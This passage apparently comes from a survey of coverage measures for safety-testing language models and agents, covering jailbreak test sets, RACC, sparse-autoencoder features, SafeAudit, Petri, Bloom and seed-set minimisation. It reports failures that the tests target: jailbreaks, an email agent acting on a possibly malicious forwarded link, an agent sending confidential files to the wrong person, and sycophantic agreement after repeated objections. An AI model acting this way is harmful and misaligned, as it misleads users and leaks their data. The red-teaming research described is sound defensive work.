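An earlier study that looked directly at unsafe behaviour seems at first to contradict these results. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, applied five criteria to four open models with 125 million to 27 billion parameters. They started with 1,500 everyday instructions and added either 500 paraphrases or 500 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. In the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text, paraphrases raised neuron coverage by an average of 3.2 percent and jailbreaks by 15.2 percent. For top-*k* coverage, the figures were 7.5 and 17.4 percent.

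But jailbreaks differ from everyday instructions in more than their effect, since they often have odd templates and unusual subjects. This comparison also includes nothing like the noise set that Ren and colleagues used. Coverage rose even in the two models without safety training, by 24 percent for one of them. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to unusual templates and more varied outputs. Both studies fit the view that neuron coverage responds to how unusual a prompt is and only incidentally to whether the model fails.

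One of the five criteria, the number of different top-*k* combinations, was little more than a count of the prompts. In the attention layers of two of the models, 1,500 instructions produced exactly 1,500 combinations, even with *k* set to one neuron per layer. Adding 500 paraphrases raised the number by 33 percent because there were a third more prompts.

Large models also cause practical problems. Zhou and colleagues needed 5.2 terabytes to store the hidden states (the vectors that pass from one layer to the next) for 8,000 queries. They judged criteria that need each neuron's range over the training data too slow for large models. Those criteria include boundary and strong activation coverage, which worked best individually as guides in the fuzzing experiment. A tester could estimate the ranges from a smaller sample, but less accurately. Thresholds don't carry over between models either.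 Zhou and colleagues set the neuron coverage threshold at 0.1 for their smallest model and 50 for their largest, so 60 percent coverage on one model can't be compared with 60 percent on another.

### Directions instead of neurons

Zhou and colleagues also found that the hidden states contain more useful information than a count of active neurons. In the last block of Llama-2-7B-Chat, the hidden states for everyday instructions, refused requests and jailbreaks formed separate clusters. But most of a model's activity has nothing to do with safety.

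*RACC*, whose name stands for representation-aware coverage criteria, tries to isolate the part that does. Its coverage units are directions, meaning weighted combinations of neurons. The procedure is as follows:

1. Sample 100 harmful prompts, spread evenly over a benchmark's categories, as a calibration set.
2. Run them through the target model and record the hidden states in four middle layers.
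3. In each layer, subtract the average vector μ and apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the 100 vectors differ most. Keep the first 64.
4. Run each test prompt *x* and compute its score on each direction *vⱼ* from its hidden state *h*(*x*): *fⱼ*(*x*) = *vⱼ* · (*h*(*x*) − μ).
5. Compute coverage from these scores in each layer, then average over the layers.

Some of the directions correspond to recognisable topics. On Vicuna, an open chatbot, the prompts that scored highest on one direction were about deception, and other directions matched workplace harassment, weapons and self-harm.

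RACC has six criteria. Safety feature coverage is the analogue of neuron coverage:

SFC = |{*j* : *fⱼ*(*x*) > 5.0 for some *x* in *T*}| / 64.

Top-k feature coverage is the share of directions that rank among the two highest for at least one prompt. Feature intensity coverage is the share of bands that the prompts reach when each direction is divided into ten bands.

The remaining three deal with combinations. Pairwise concept coverage counts pairs of directions that the same prompt activates:

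PCC = |{(*i*, *j*) : *i* < *j*, and *fᵢ*(*x*) > 2.5 and *fⱼ*(*x*) > 2.5 for some *x* in *T*}| / 2,016,

where 2,016 is the number of pairs that 64 directions can form. For semantic cluster coverage, an algorithm sorts the calibration prompts into 32 clusters, and

SCC = |{*m* : cluster *m* is the nearest one for some *x* in *T*}| / 32.

Cluster boundary coverage is the share of clusters that have at least one test more than a set distance from the cluster's centre. It is meant to reward prompts that fall between familiar kinds of request. The 100 calibration prompts provide only about three per cluster, which is little evidence for where a cluster ends.

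#### The controlled test sets

The experiments used three open chat models with about 7 billion parameters each (Vicuna, Llama-2 and Qwen-2.5) and two benchmarks, SORRY-Bench and the harmful part of OR-Bench. The researchers took a set of plain harmful prompts from each benchmark and enlarged it in four ways, adding the same number of prompts each time. Successful jailbreaks should raise coverage most, followed by further harmful prompts from the benchmark. Paraphrases and harmless instructions should barely raise it. The table gives the change in coverage averaged over the three models, with RACC's six criteria combined into one score and five neuron-based criteria into another.

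| Prompts added | RACC, SORRY-Bench | Neurons, SORRY-Bench | RACC, OR-Bench | Neurons, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreaks | +7.67% | +9.60% | +17.89% | +12.89% |
| More harmful prompts | +5.82% | +8.75% | +11.02% | +7.90% |
| Paraphrases | +1.74% | +7.77% | +6.74% | +21.65% |
| Harmless instructions | +0.76% | +21.56% | +2.68% | +43.26% |

RACC's combined score gives the expected order on both benchmarks. The neuron score rises most for harmless instructions, so it would mislead anyone using it to build a safety test. When harmless instructions replaced some of the harmful prompts in the SORRY-Bench set, RACC's score fell by 4.90 percent while the neuron score rose by 16.76 percent.

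The neuron average combines criteria that behave differently. On SORRY-Bench, harmless instructions raised simple neuron coverage by only 0.56 percent, because it was already at 99 percent. The large increase in the average came mainly from the two top-*k* measures and a count of activation clusters.

Individual RACC criteria are less orderly than the combined score. Three of them break the paper's own predictions even after averaging over the models:

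- On SORRY-Bench, jailbreaks raised safety feature coverage by 5.01 percent, slightly less than the 5.18 percent from ordinary harmful prompts.
- Also on SORRY-Bench, replacing some prompts with jailbreaks lowered cluster boundary coverage by 0.39 percent, when it should have risen.
- On OR-Bench, paraphrases raised top-k feature coverage by 15.36 percent, against 15.19 percent for new harmful prompts.

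These misses are small, but there were larger ones in a check of the settings on Vicuna. *RACC* says that jailbreaks consistently raise coverage substantially more than ordinary harmful prompts do on the three single-direction criteria, whatever the thresholds. In its reported results, jailbreaks raise coverage more in only one of 24 columns. For safety feature coverage with a threshold of 8.0 on SORRY-Bench, ordinary harmful prompts raised coverage by 38 percent and jailbreaks by 3 percent.

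Chance may account for some of this. Three separate experiments use the default configuration for Vicuna on SORRY-Bench, and in them jailbreaks score higher than ordinary prompts on the combined score by 0.01, 0.29 and 4.44 percentage points. There is fairly strong evidence that RACC discounts harmless and repeated prompts, but much weaker evidence, at least for Vicuna, that it favours prompts that make the model fail.

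#### Sorting and sampling prompts

A tester with too many prompts can also use a coverage measure to choose which ones to run. In one experiment, half of each pool of prompts consisted of paraphrases and harmless instructions. The researchers ranked batches of prompts by how much coverage they added to a fixed starting set. With RACC's combined score, the top half of the ranking contained 70 percent of the useful prompts on SORRY-Bench and 67 percent on OR-Bench. With the neuron score, it contained 25 and 38 percent, which is worse than the roughly 50 percent expected from a random order.

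In a second experiment, failed jailbreak attempts made up 70 percent of the pool. Halfway through the ranking, RACC's combined score had selected an average of 110 successful attempts, compared with 89 for the neuron score. RACC had also reached 37 of the benchmark's 44 categories, while the neuron score had reached 33. The advantage varied by model and was small on Llama-2, where RACC's three combination criteria had found 74 successes by the halfway point and the neuron score 72.

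Neuron-based criteria are a weak baseline, however. A classifier for harmful requests could remove the harmless instructions without access to the target model, and text embeddings could remove many of the paraphrases. The comparison included neither method, so it is unclear how much the target model's activations contribute.

#### What the calibration set leaves out

RACC can measure only variation that its calibration prompts contain. *RACC* demonstrates this by calibrating on two categories of harm and scoring test sets of equal size, each covering two categories. Compared with a test set whose categories were both in the calibration prompts, the combined score was 10 percent lower when one was missing and 25 percent lower when both were. *RACC* reasonably presents this as evidence that the criteria measure the intended concepts, but it also means that test sets score lower for covering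 harms that the calibration prompts omit.

RACC gives higher scores to prompt sets that cover more of the known categories. For sets of 100 prompts, going from two categories to ten raised the combined score by 52 percent and the neuron score by 1 percent. But a tester who has category labels can get the same information from a grid.

The 100 calibration prompts are also all harmful, so principal component analysis finds how harmful prompts differ from one another, such as in subject, and not necessarily what separates them from harmless ones. One of the paper's examples suggests that this matters, because an innocent question about how the model protects user data from hackers added more to pairwise coverage on OR-Bench than any other prompt. It activated 24 directions and so covered 276 pairs, or 14 percent of the total. Many failures also begin with innocent questions, as when a model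 agrees with a user's bad arithmetic or invents a source. RACC treats such prompts as invalid, so a tester interested in those failures would need a different calibration set.

The method also needs tuning for each model. On SORRY-Bench, with the default thresholds, the plain set already activated 99 percent of the directions in Qwen-2.5 and practically all the pairs, so coverage on those two criteria could hardly rise further. AdaRACC, a variant that derives the thresholds from the calibration prompts, might solve this, but its published results cover only Vicuna.

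All three main models are old and small by current standards, and the largest model tested, a version of Vicuna, has 13 billion parameters. On that model, harmless instructions still barely raised the combined score (by 0.14 percent on SORRY-Bench). Jailbreaks raised it clearly more than ordinary harmful prompts did on SORRY-Bench (5.88 against 3.25 percent), but the difference was negligible on OR-Bench (5.14 against 5.04). Unlike many newer models, none of these writes out long reasoning before it answers. RACC scores only the prompt, so it would miss anything that goes wrong during the reasoning. In that respect it is a form of input coverage that uses the target model's own representation instead of a list of topics.

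### Features from sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders offer units that don't depend on a list of known harms. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activation vector as a combination of a few *features* drawn from a very large dictionary. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as legal language or an apology. For an activation vector **x** and a matrix of learned weights *W*, the autoencoder computes

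**z** = ReLU(**x***W*) and **x̂** = **z***W*ᵀ.

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, **z** lists how active each feature is, and **x̂** is the reconstruction. Training minimises ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ‖**z**‖₁. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second keeps most features at zero.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, use these features to find gaps in training data. They count a feature as active in a text if its highest value on any token exceeds a threshold. A feature that responds strongly to a single word therefore counts, whereas averaging over the text might have hidden it. A language model reads descriptions of the features and picks out those relevant to the task. Then

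feature activation coverage = relevant features active in the new data / relevant features active in a large reference collection.

Unlike a neuron-coverage score, this tells the tester what is missing in words. To fill the gaps, Li and colleagues take each relevant feature that occurs in the reference collection but not in the starting data, and proceed as follows:

1. Ask a language model to write a few texts from the feature's description.
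2. Measure how strongly each text activates the feature, and pick one strong and one weak example.
3. Show the language model both examples and ask for more texts.
4. Keep the texts that activate the feature above the threshold.

Suppose a tester's privacy prompts never activate a feature for medical records. Step 1 might produce a request to summarise a patient's file and a vague question about hospitals. The first would probably activate the feature strongly and the second weakly, so the generator could use both as examples and aim for prompts more like the first. The check in step 4 guards against a common problem with grids, where a prompt counts towards a category it belongs to only in name.

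The evidence so far comes from training models rather than testing them. Li and colleagues report a correlation of 0.95 between feature coverage and the performance of models trained on the data. On an instruction-following benchmark, training on 2,000 texts written to fill gaps in coverage worked about as well as training on 300,000 from an earlier method. This shows that the features can steer a generator towards useful variety, but not that prompts with higher feature coverage expose more failures, since a text can teach a model something without being hard for it. A direct test would compare a generator guided by missing features with one guided by text embeddings, giving both the same budget and counting the distinct failures each finds.

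Feature coverage still requires human choices. A harm that is absent from the reference collection can't appear in the list of gaps, and a feature with a misleading description may be left out of the list of relevant ones. The dictionary also varies between training runs. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. For a dictionary of about 131,000 features on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features were shared between runs. Autoencoders with the ReLU design described above were more stable than a popular newer type.

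The same prompts, run on the same model, could therefore reach 90 percent of the relevant features in one autoencoder's dictionary and a noticeably smaller share in another's. Testers who want to compare coverage over time need to keep the same autoencoder. If they train several, they can also check whether a gap appears in more than one before trying to fill it.

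## Coverage of multi-turn conversations and agents' tool use

Every coverage unit so far describes a single prompt, the answer to it, or the activations it produces. Some failures appear only after several turns. A model might correctly tell a user that Sydney is not the capital of Australia, then agree that it is when the user objects for the third time. Agents have even more chances to go wrong, because they call tools, read the results and act on them, often many times for one request.

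*Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an email agent that had to deal with an invoice using the payment link in the same email. The agent replied to the right email but took the link from a different thread, which contained a forwarded and possibly malicious message. The request was harmless and the reply looked correct, so to see the error, a tester has to record the agent's *trace*, the sequence of its tool calls with their inputs and results. Security fuzzers for agents also find many problems that span several steps. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 302 of the 365 vulnerabilities confirmed in 20 open-source agent applications involved more than one tool.

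### Tools, pairs, states and rules

Suppose an office agent has three tools: *look up* finds a contact, *ask* puts a question to the user, and *send* sends an email. The simplest measure is tool coverage, the share of the tools that the agent calls at least once. Pair coverage also takes order into account, much as AFL does with blocks of code:

pair coverage = different ordered pairs of consecutive calls / *n*²,

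where *n* is the number of tools. Three tools give nine ordered pairs, including repeats such as two lookups in a row. A tester runs three requests:

| Request | Calls the agent makes | New pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Send the agenda to Priya | look up → ask → send | look up–ask, ask–send |
| Send the agenda to Priya and Tom | look up → look up → ask → send | look up–look up |
| Send the agenda to the billing head | look up → send | look up–send |

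The first request alone gives 100 percent tool coverage, but all three together cover four of the nine pairs, or 44 percent. Two of the five missing pairs could be failures. Send–send might be a duplicate email, and send–ask might be a request for permission after the email has been sent.

Pair coverage is a form of response coverage, because the tester writes the requests but the agent chooses the calls. A careful agent may never send something and then ask for permission, whatever the tests, so low pair coverage can mean either weak tests or good behaviour. Longer sequences show more, but their number grows quickly, from 400 ordered pairs to 8,000 ordered triples for twenty tools.

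Pairs also leave out what the tools return. Chen and colleagues give an example in which a search for the billing head finds two people, an employee and an outside contractor, and the agent sends confidential files to the first on the list. It would make the same calls if the search had found only one person. State coverage can separate the two cases. The tester picks the facts that matter, such as the number of matches (none, one or several), whether the user has confirmed the recipient, and whether the email has gone out. These make 12 possible states, and coverage is the share that the tests reach. As with category grids, each added fact multiplies the number of states.

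A fourth unit is a safety rule. Rule coverage is requirement coverage measured on traces, so a rule counts as covered only if the situation it applies to arises in at least one trace. Suppose the agent must confirm the recipient before it sends a confidential file. None of the three requests involves a confidential file, so the agent obeys the rule only because it never applies. Replacing the agenda with a payroll spreadsheet would test the rule.

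Testers can use similar units to measure coverage of conversations without tools. If a tester sorts the user's turns into three kinds (making a claim, objecting, citing expertise) and the model's answers into three (correcting, hedging, agreeing), one exchange has nine possible combinations and two exchanges have 81. If a model gives way to repeated objections, the tester would see a correction followed, some turns later, by agreement.

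### Using a benchmark's rules to find its gaps

Rule coverage needs a list of rules, and many benchmarks for agents consist only of test cases. Chen and colleagues' method, SafeAudit, derives rules from the cases and then looks for failures that the rules don't prevent. It generates the new tests in two steps:

1. A language model reads descriptions of the agent's tools and writes 25 failure patterns. Each has a user's goal, a chain of about three to five tool calls, and a point where one call relies on information that an earlier call left ambiguous, out of date or misleading.
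2. The model turns each pattern into 20 concrete tests, varying the user's job, the business setting and how much the user leaves to the agent. This makes 500 tests.

The second half of the method works on the existing benchmark:

3. A language model writes a rule for each benchmark case, beginning with MUST or MUST NOT, that should prevent the failure in that case.
4. A greedy algorithm adds each rule to the agent's system prompt (its standing instructions) and picks the one that makes the agent safe on the most cases. It sets those cases aside and repeats until none are left. People then remove redundant rules.
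5. The agent runs the 500 new tests with the chosen rules, one rule at a time. A test drops out as soon as the judge, a language model trained for the task, rates the agent's behaviour safe.

The result is

uncovered rate = tests still unsafe after every rule / all generated tests.

With GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, step 4 produced between 7 and 20 rules per environment. In one benchmark's email environment, which had 12 rules, 282 of the 500 new tests remained unsafe, an uncovered rate of 56.4 percent.

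Chen and colleagues applied the method to four environments in each of three benchmarks, with three agent models. They compared it with DirectGen, which asks a language model for failure patterns without working through tool chains, and with an adapted version of SIRAJ, an earlier method that starts from risk categories. The table shows uncovered rates averaged over environments and models.

| Benchmark | DirectGen | SIRAJ | SafeAudit |
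|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 17% | 28% | 46% |
| AgentHarm | 5% | 10% | 13% |
| ToolSafety | 18% | 28% | 35% |

SafeAudit had the highest rate in 31 of the 36 combinations of environment and model. The rate was below 20 percent in 17 of the 36, including all 12 for AgentHarm, although the paper's main claim is that existing benchmarks miss more than 20 percent of unsafe behaviour.

Some of SafeAudit's lead may come from its generator prompt, which includes an instruction to discard patterns that simple rules would block. This is close to requesting a high uncovered rate, and the published prompt for DirectGen has no such instruction. The lead also depends on the judge. In the email environment, it shrank from 24.6 to 12.2 percentage points when GPT-4.1 was the judge, though SafeAudit stayed ahead in all four environments that Chen and colleagues checked.

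The uncovered rate also depends heavily on the agent. In five Agent-SafetyBench environments, it ranged from 6.6 to 13.4 percent for GPT-5 and from 27.8 to 46.4 percent for Qwen3-32B, an open model. A test can remain unsafe because the benchmark implies no suitable rule, or because the agent has a suitable rule and fails to apply it. The rate doesn't distinguish between these causes, so it is better for comparing sets of tests on one agent than for estimating the share of dangers a benchmark misses.

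Chance also affects the rate. The published algorithm tries each rule separately, so the order of the rules would make no difference if the agent behaved identically on every run. But when Chen and colleagues shuffled the rules, the rate varied with a standard deviation of 5 to 9 percentage points. Repeated runs can also make a benchmark look more complete than it is, because a test that fails nine times in ten, whatever the rule, has only a 28 percent chance of failing all 12 runs in the email environment.

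Chen and colleagues found that the uncovered rate rose and then levelled off as they increased the number of tests from 10 to 100, and they interpret this as a coverage curve. But the rate is a share of the tests, so if the tests came in random order, its expected value would be the same for 10 as for 100. A better curve would plot the number of different uncovered patterns, which cannot fall as tests are added.

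To tell patterns apart, SafeAudit labels each failure with one of five mechanisms (ambiguity, outdated information, missing information, use of the wrong item, or too much trust in a source) and one of four stages (retrieving information, matching it to a tool's inputs, acting, or checking the result). A third, free-form label describes what separates the right action from the wrong one, such as a person's role. In most environments, more than half of SafeAudit's uncovered failures had a combination of labels absent from the benchmark. This share is hard to interpret because a language model decides whether two free-form labels mean the same thing. The 20 combinations of mechanism and stage would make a more stable grid.

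### Pruning the search with written rules

SafeAudit leaves it to a language model to think of tool chains, and a model may propose chains that can't run or keep returning to familiar ones. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Implicit Regulatory Compliance in LLM Tool Invocation via Logic-Guided Synthesis*, use a search program for this step, with rules from published regulations and standards to limit it:

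1. A language model extracts rules from a regulation and writes each in one of two logical forms. The first, ¬((¬*A*) U *B*), forbids *B* until *A* has happened. The second, □(*A* → ◇*B*), requires every *A* to lead to *B* eventually. A program discards rules that mention functions the tools don't have.
2. The search builds a sequence one call at a time. If a call can't run in the current state or would break a rule, the search abandons it and tries another, until the sequence reaches a set length.
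3. A program removes the safety steps, and a language model writes a request from the rest. The sequence "create user, verify, grant access" becomes a request to create a user and grant them access.
4. The target model gets the request, the tools and the regulation, and writes a program that calls the tools. It passes if the program achieves the goal and also obeys the rules.

In the office example, a rule against sending before asking would leave 14 of the 27 possible three-call sequences. Rejecting *send* as the first call removes nine of them, so the search doesn't have to examine those nine individually. Rules of the second form allow less early rejection, because the required call could still come later.

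Song and colleagues applied this to online banking, remote healthcare and smart homes. They compared the pair coverage of the generated sequences with that of sequences GPT-5-mini wrote when asked for variety.

| Pair coverage | GPT-5-mini | Rule-guided search |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 28.4% | 42.6% |
| Financial services | 23.4% | 85.6% |
| Smart home | 30.1% | 63.3% |

The largest gain is in healthcare according to the paper's text, but in financial services according to its table. The search also reached every safety-critical function in all three domains, while GPT-5-mini missed one of seven in healthcare and two of ten in smart homes. Longer sequences contain more pairs, so the comparison is fair only if both methods produced sequences of similar length.

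These figures describe the reference solutions. A target model may solve the task with different calls, so a tester would have to measure pair coverage again on the target's own traces. The wording of the request also affects the pass rate. Song and colleagues wrote each sequence both as a list of steps and as a goal. On the smart-home tasks, GPT-5 passed 75 percent of the tests with step-by-step requests and 28 percent of those with goals, although both versions covered the same pairs.

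Both forms of rule cover only the order of calls. They can require a check before a bank transfer but can't limit the amount, and they would miss the payment link from the wrong email. People also had to review the output, accepting 73.9 percent of the extracted rules and 70.6 percent of the generated tests, and keeping 240 tasks.

### Code coverage in the tools

Code coverage becomes useful again for the tools an agent calls, because they are ordinary programs. In *ToFu*, Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026) test these tools directly with a coverage-guided fuzzer that keeps mutated inputs in the format each tool requires. They ran it on 273 servers that offer tools to agents and verified 253 bugs in 118 of those servers.

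Ananto and colleagues used coverage to guide the search and added 74 checks for particular kinds of unsafe behaviour to identify bugs. The checks were needed because a file tool can open a file outside its permitted folder and still finish normally. In longer runs on 34 servers, 73 percent of the tools reached 90 percent of their final coverage within a minute. The researchers removed several components in turn, but never the coverage guidance, so its contribution is unknown. Good seeds clearly helped, because the search found 43 percent fewer suspected bugs without them.

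This method tests one call at a time and bypasses the model, so full coverage of the *send* tool's code would not show whether the agent emails the right person. But a tester could run the whole agent and record which branches of the tools' code execute. A request would then be worth keeping if it made *look up* execute its code for "no such contact" for the first time. This would restore AFL's test for new behaviour, at least for the part of the agent that is ordinary code.

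### Petri and Bloom

Anthropic's open-source tools Petri and Bloom use language models to expand short descriptions written by people into whole conversations. Petri explores many behaviours, while Bloom measures how often one chosen behaviour occurs.

The documentation for the current version of Meridian Labs' Inspect Petri lists more than 170 built-in seeds. One tests for sycophancy towards a user in a manic episode. An auditor model reads the seed, invents the user, writes the target's system prompt and holds a conversation of up to 30 turns with the target, simulating the results of any tools. If the target resists, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try something else. A judge then scores the transcript on 38 dimensions.

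In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), the team adds seeds by brainstorming widely, dropping ideas that seem redundant or unclear, trying drafts on a few models, and revising them after reading the transcripts. Version 2.0 added 70 seeds in this way, for a total of 181. The team thus relies on human judgement where fuzzing uses a coverage measure. Anthropic warns that scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute size depends on the largely arbitrary number of seeds that could trigger each behaviour. A seed can also run without testing anything. After edits to make the scenarios more realistic, some models simply missed the opportunity to misbehave.

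Petri 3.0 came out in May 2026. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic transferred the project to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, at the same time. According to Anthropic, the new version lets users change the auditor and the target separately, and integrates Bloom. An add-on, Dish, can test a model with its real system prompt and the software that normally surrounds it.

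Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, use "seed" for a configuration file that contains a description of the behaviour, optional example transcripts and the settings for a run. Bloom then works in four stages:

1. *Understanding.* A model reads the description and examples and writes a fuller account of the behaviour and how it might arise.
2. *Ideation.* A model writes detailed scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user, a system prompt and any tools.
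3. *Rollout.* A model plays the user and the tools in each scenario until the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches its maximum length.
4. *Judgment.* A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the behaviour, and a second model summarises the whole set.

The main result is the share of conversations that score at least 7. A diversity setting controls how many scenarios are new and how many are variations. At 0.2, a set of 50 has ten base scenarios, each with four variants. At the maximum, the model writes 50 separate scenarios, but they could still be very similar. The scenarios also depend on which model writes them. In a test with political questions, switching from Claude Opus 4.1 to GPT-5 made most of the questions neutral.

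The table compares Petri and the original version of Bloom with a coverage-guided fuzzer.

| Part of the loop | Petri | Bloom |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds | Library of scenario instructions | Description of one behaviour, with optional examples |
| Mutation | Auditor fills in new details in each run | Model writes scenarios and variants |
| Adapting within a conversation | Yes, with rollback | Yes, without rollback |
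| Judge | Scores many dimensions | Scores the chosen behaviour and a few other qualities |
| Coverage measurement | None built in | Diversity rating after the run |
| Keeping tests that reach something new | By hand, when people revise the library | None |

Neither tool automatically picks out conversations that reached something new and uses them as seeds for the next round. SafeAudit doesn't either. Chen and colleagues call its generation "largely open-loop" and suggest feeding the failures found so far back to the generator.

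A tester could add the step by listing the pairs, states and rules in each batch of transcripts and asking the generator for scenarios that fill the gaps. However, the generator could easily fill the gap for send–ask by writing a request that tells the agent to send the email and then ask a question. Pair coverage would rise, but the test would no longer show what the agent does when it has to choose the order itself.

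## Reducing a seed set without losing coverage

If a search keeps every prompt that reaches something new, it will accumulate redundant prompts, because a later prompt can cover everything an earlier one did. Among the office agent's three requests, the one to send the agenda to Priya covered two new pairs of tool calls, but the later request that added Tom covers both of those pairs and one more. The tester can drop the earlier request and still cover all four pairs. Seed-set minimisation looks for the largest number of prompts that can be dropped from the whole set without losing coverage.

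### Minimisation as set cover

Let Φ(*s*) be the coverage units that a prompt *s* reaches, and *S* the full seed set. The task is to find the smallest subset *S′* of *S* for which

⋃ Φ(*s*) over *s* in *S′* = ⋃ Φ(*s*) over *s* in *S*.

This is the set-cover problem. It is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that always finds the smallest subset quickly. The standard approximation is a greedy algorithm:

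1. Mark every unit as uncovered.
2. Pick the prompt that reaches the most uncovered units, and mark those units as covered.
3. Repeat step 2 until no uncovered units remain.

Suppose the units are three privacy rules, a1 to a3, and three honesty rules, b1 to b3. The tester has three scenarios:

| Prompt | Units it reaches |
|---|---|
| T | a1, a2, a3 |
| B | b1, b2, b3 |
| G | a2, a3, b2, b3 |

The greedy algorithm picks G first, because G reaches four units while T and B each reach three. That leaves a1, which only T reaches, and b1, which only B reaches, so the algorithm keeps all three prompts even though T and B alone would cover every unit.

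The greedy set is at most H(*m*) times the size of the smallest possible one, where *m* is the number of units and H(*m*) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*, or roughly ln *m* + 0.58. With six units the factor is 2.45, so the algorithm could have kept at most four prompts. With the 420 units in ASTRAL's grid, it is 6.6. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *RandSet* that, under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can guarantee a substantially better factor.

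A tester who can run only *k* prompts can stop the greedy algorithm after it has picked *k*. Those prompts will cover at least 63 percent (1 − 1/*e*) of what the best *k* prompts could cover. When *k* is two, the algorithm picks G and either T or B, which together cover five of the six units.

Set cover is useful when a prompt can cover several units, as with policy requirements, tool pairs and activation directions. It isn't needed for a grid in which each prompt belongs to exactly one cell, because keeping one prompt per filled cell is already optimal.

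#### Exact answers and costs

Some simple rules can shrink the problem before the greedy algorithm has to guess. MoonLight, the tool that Herrera and colleagues built for their 2019 study of fuzzing seeds, applies these:

- Keep any seed that is the only one to reach some unit.
- Delete any seed whose units are all reached by another single seed.
- Delete a unit if every seed that reaches some other unit also reaches this one, since covering the other unit will cover both.

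The first rule alone solves the example, because T is the only prompt that reaches a1 and B is the only one that reaches b1. MoonLight makes a greedy choice only when no rule applies.

*Seed Selection for Successful Fuzzing* (Herrera, Gunadi and colleagues, 2021) went further and used an exact solver. Its tool, OptiMin, gives the solver hard constraints that require at least one seed for each unit, such as "keep T or G" for a2, and soft constraints that favour leaving each seed out. The solver satisfies all the hard constraints and as many soft ones as it can, which gives the smallest possible set. Such problems can in theory take impossibly long to solve, but Herrera and colleagues solved those from real seed collections in reasonable time. Most prompt sets are smaller than those collections, so a tester should probably try an exact solver first.

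The smallest set of prompts may not be the cheapest to run. Suppose a twenty-turn conversation T reaches a1, a2 and a3 and costs 40 cents to run and judge, while three single questions reach one unit each and cost 2 cents apiece. Minimising the number of prompts keeps T, while minimising the cost keeps the three questions and saves 34 cents. The weighted greedy algorithm picks the prompt that reaches the most uncovered units for each cent it costs. A cheap seed may be worth keeping even if an expensive one reaches all its units, so the rule for deleting seeds also changes.

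### What minimisation does for software fuzzing

In *Optimizing Seed Selection for Fuzzing*, Rebert, Cha and colleagues (2014) compared six selection algorithms over more than 650 days of processor time. They found 240 bugs in eight applications, and the choice of algorithm made a large difference. It is less clear which algorithm is best. Rebert and colleagues warn that the selection strategies in Peach, an established fuzzer, may be no better than choosing at random. But Herrera and colleagues (2019) report that an algorithm based on Peach's tool found the most bugs in the same experiments, even though another algorithm reduced the seed sets better.

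For the 2019 study, Herrera and colleagues collected files from the web and reduced each collection with afl-cmin, with MoonLight, and with Minset, a greedy tool. They also tested the full collections and near-empty files, and ran AFL thirty times for 18 hours from each starting set. The reductions were often enormous:

| Target program | Full collection | afl-cmin | Minset | MoonLight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
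| guetzli (JPEG images) | 120,000 | 463 | 17 | 16 |
| Poppler (PDF files) | 99,984 | 1,318 | 189 | 209 |
| FreeType (fonts) | 466 | 73 | 23 | 23 |

AFL found the bug in guetzli only when the seed set was minimised. Guetzli ran only about six times a second, so AFL never finished its first pass over the full collection of 120,000 files. It found the bug in 2 of 30 trials with the afl-cmin set, 10 with Minset's and 11 with MoonLight's. For FreeType, the full collection did about as well as the reduced sets. Herrera and colleagues therefore recommend minimisation for collections of thousands of files and see little use for it below a few hundred.

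Prompt testing is like the guetzli case, but slower. At five seconds per prompt, one pass over 120,000 prompts would take almost a week, so minimisation is likely to be worthwhile for much smaller collections than in ordinary fuzzing.

No starting set led AFL to all 33 bugs that the campaign found in real-world programs. The afl-cmin sets missed seven, Minset's missed six and MoonLight's missed five. Some of these misses had little to do with coverage. AFL found one bug in an audio program only when it started from Minset's files, and the researchers traced the bug to two seeds that only Minset had selected. MoonLight had kept three seeds with similar coverage, but AFL ran about 2.5 million tests from them, compared with 8 million from Minset's two, because the file names affected AFL's schedule.

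Fuzzing from a nearly empty file also found some bugs that the reduced sets rarely or never exposed. In an image library, it exposed an infinite loop in 11 of 30 trials, while no reduced set did so in more than 2. Herrera and colleagues suggest adding such a file to any seed set. The equivalent for prompts would be a few very plain questions, which coverage-based selection might leave out because each reaches only one or two units.

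The 2021 study by Herrera and colleagues, which used more than 33 years of processor time, concluded more firmly that minimised sets performed better than single seeds, empty seeds and large collections. But the benefit depends on the fuzzer. In a side experiment on a program that reads executable files, the researchers reduced 104,737 files to 366. Starting from the reduced set instead of a single valid file clearly improved AFL++'s coverage, to about 60 percent of the code, but made almost no difference to two other fuzzers.

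#### Choosing seeds without measuring coverage

Measuring coverage can be slow. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Initial Seeds for Better JVM Fuzzing*, tested the Java Virtual Machine, the software that runs Java programs. Each seed was a Java program, and measuring its coverage took about 500 seconds, so they tried choosing seeds by features of the programs, including their words, their syntax and the possible orders of their instructions. They turned these features into vectors and used furthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the seed furthest from the centre of those already chosen.

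The version based on the order of instructions took about 30 seconds and did better than the methods based on coverage or on short trial runs. Gao and colleagues report improvements of 142 to 269 percent over the full seed set and recommend keeping half the seeds. A tester could apply the same method to prompt embeddings and select seeds without first running the target model. But furthest-point sampling, like the diversity scores, can favour irrelevant prompts.

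### Selecting again during a run

A deterministic algorithm returns the same subset for as long as the seed set stays the same. If the search gets stuck, it will go on changing the same few seeds. Xie and colleagues avoid this in RandSet by choosing a new random subset before every round:

1. Shuffle the seed set.
2. Go through it once, keeping each seed that reaches a unit not yet covered, and stop when every unit is covered.
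3. Take the newest seed in this subset, change it in many ways and run the results.
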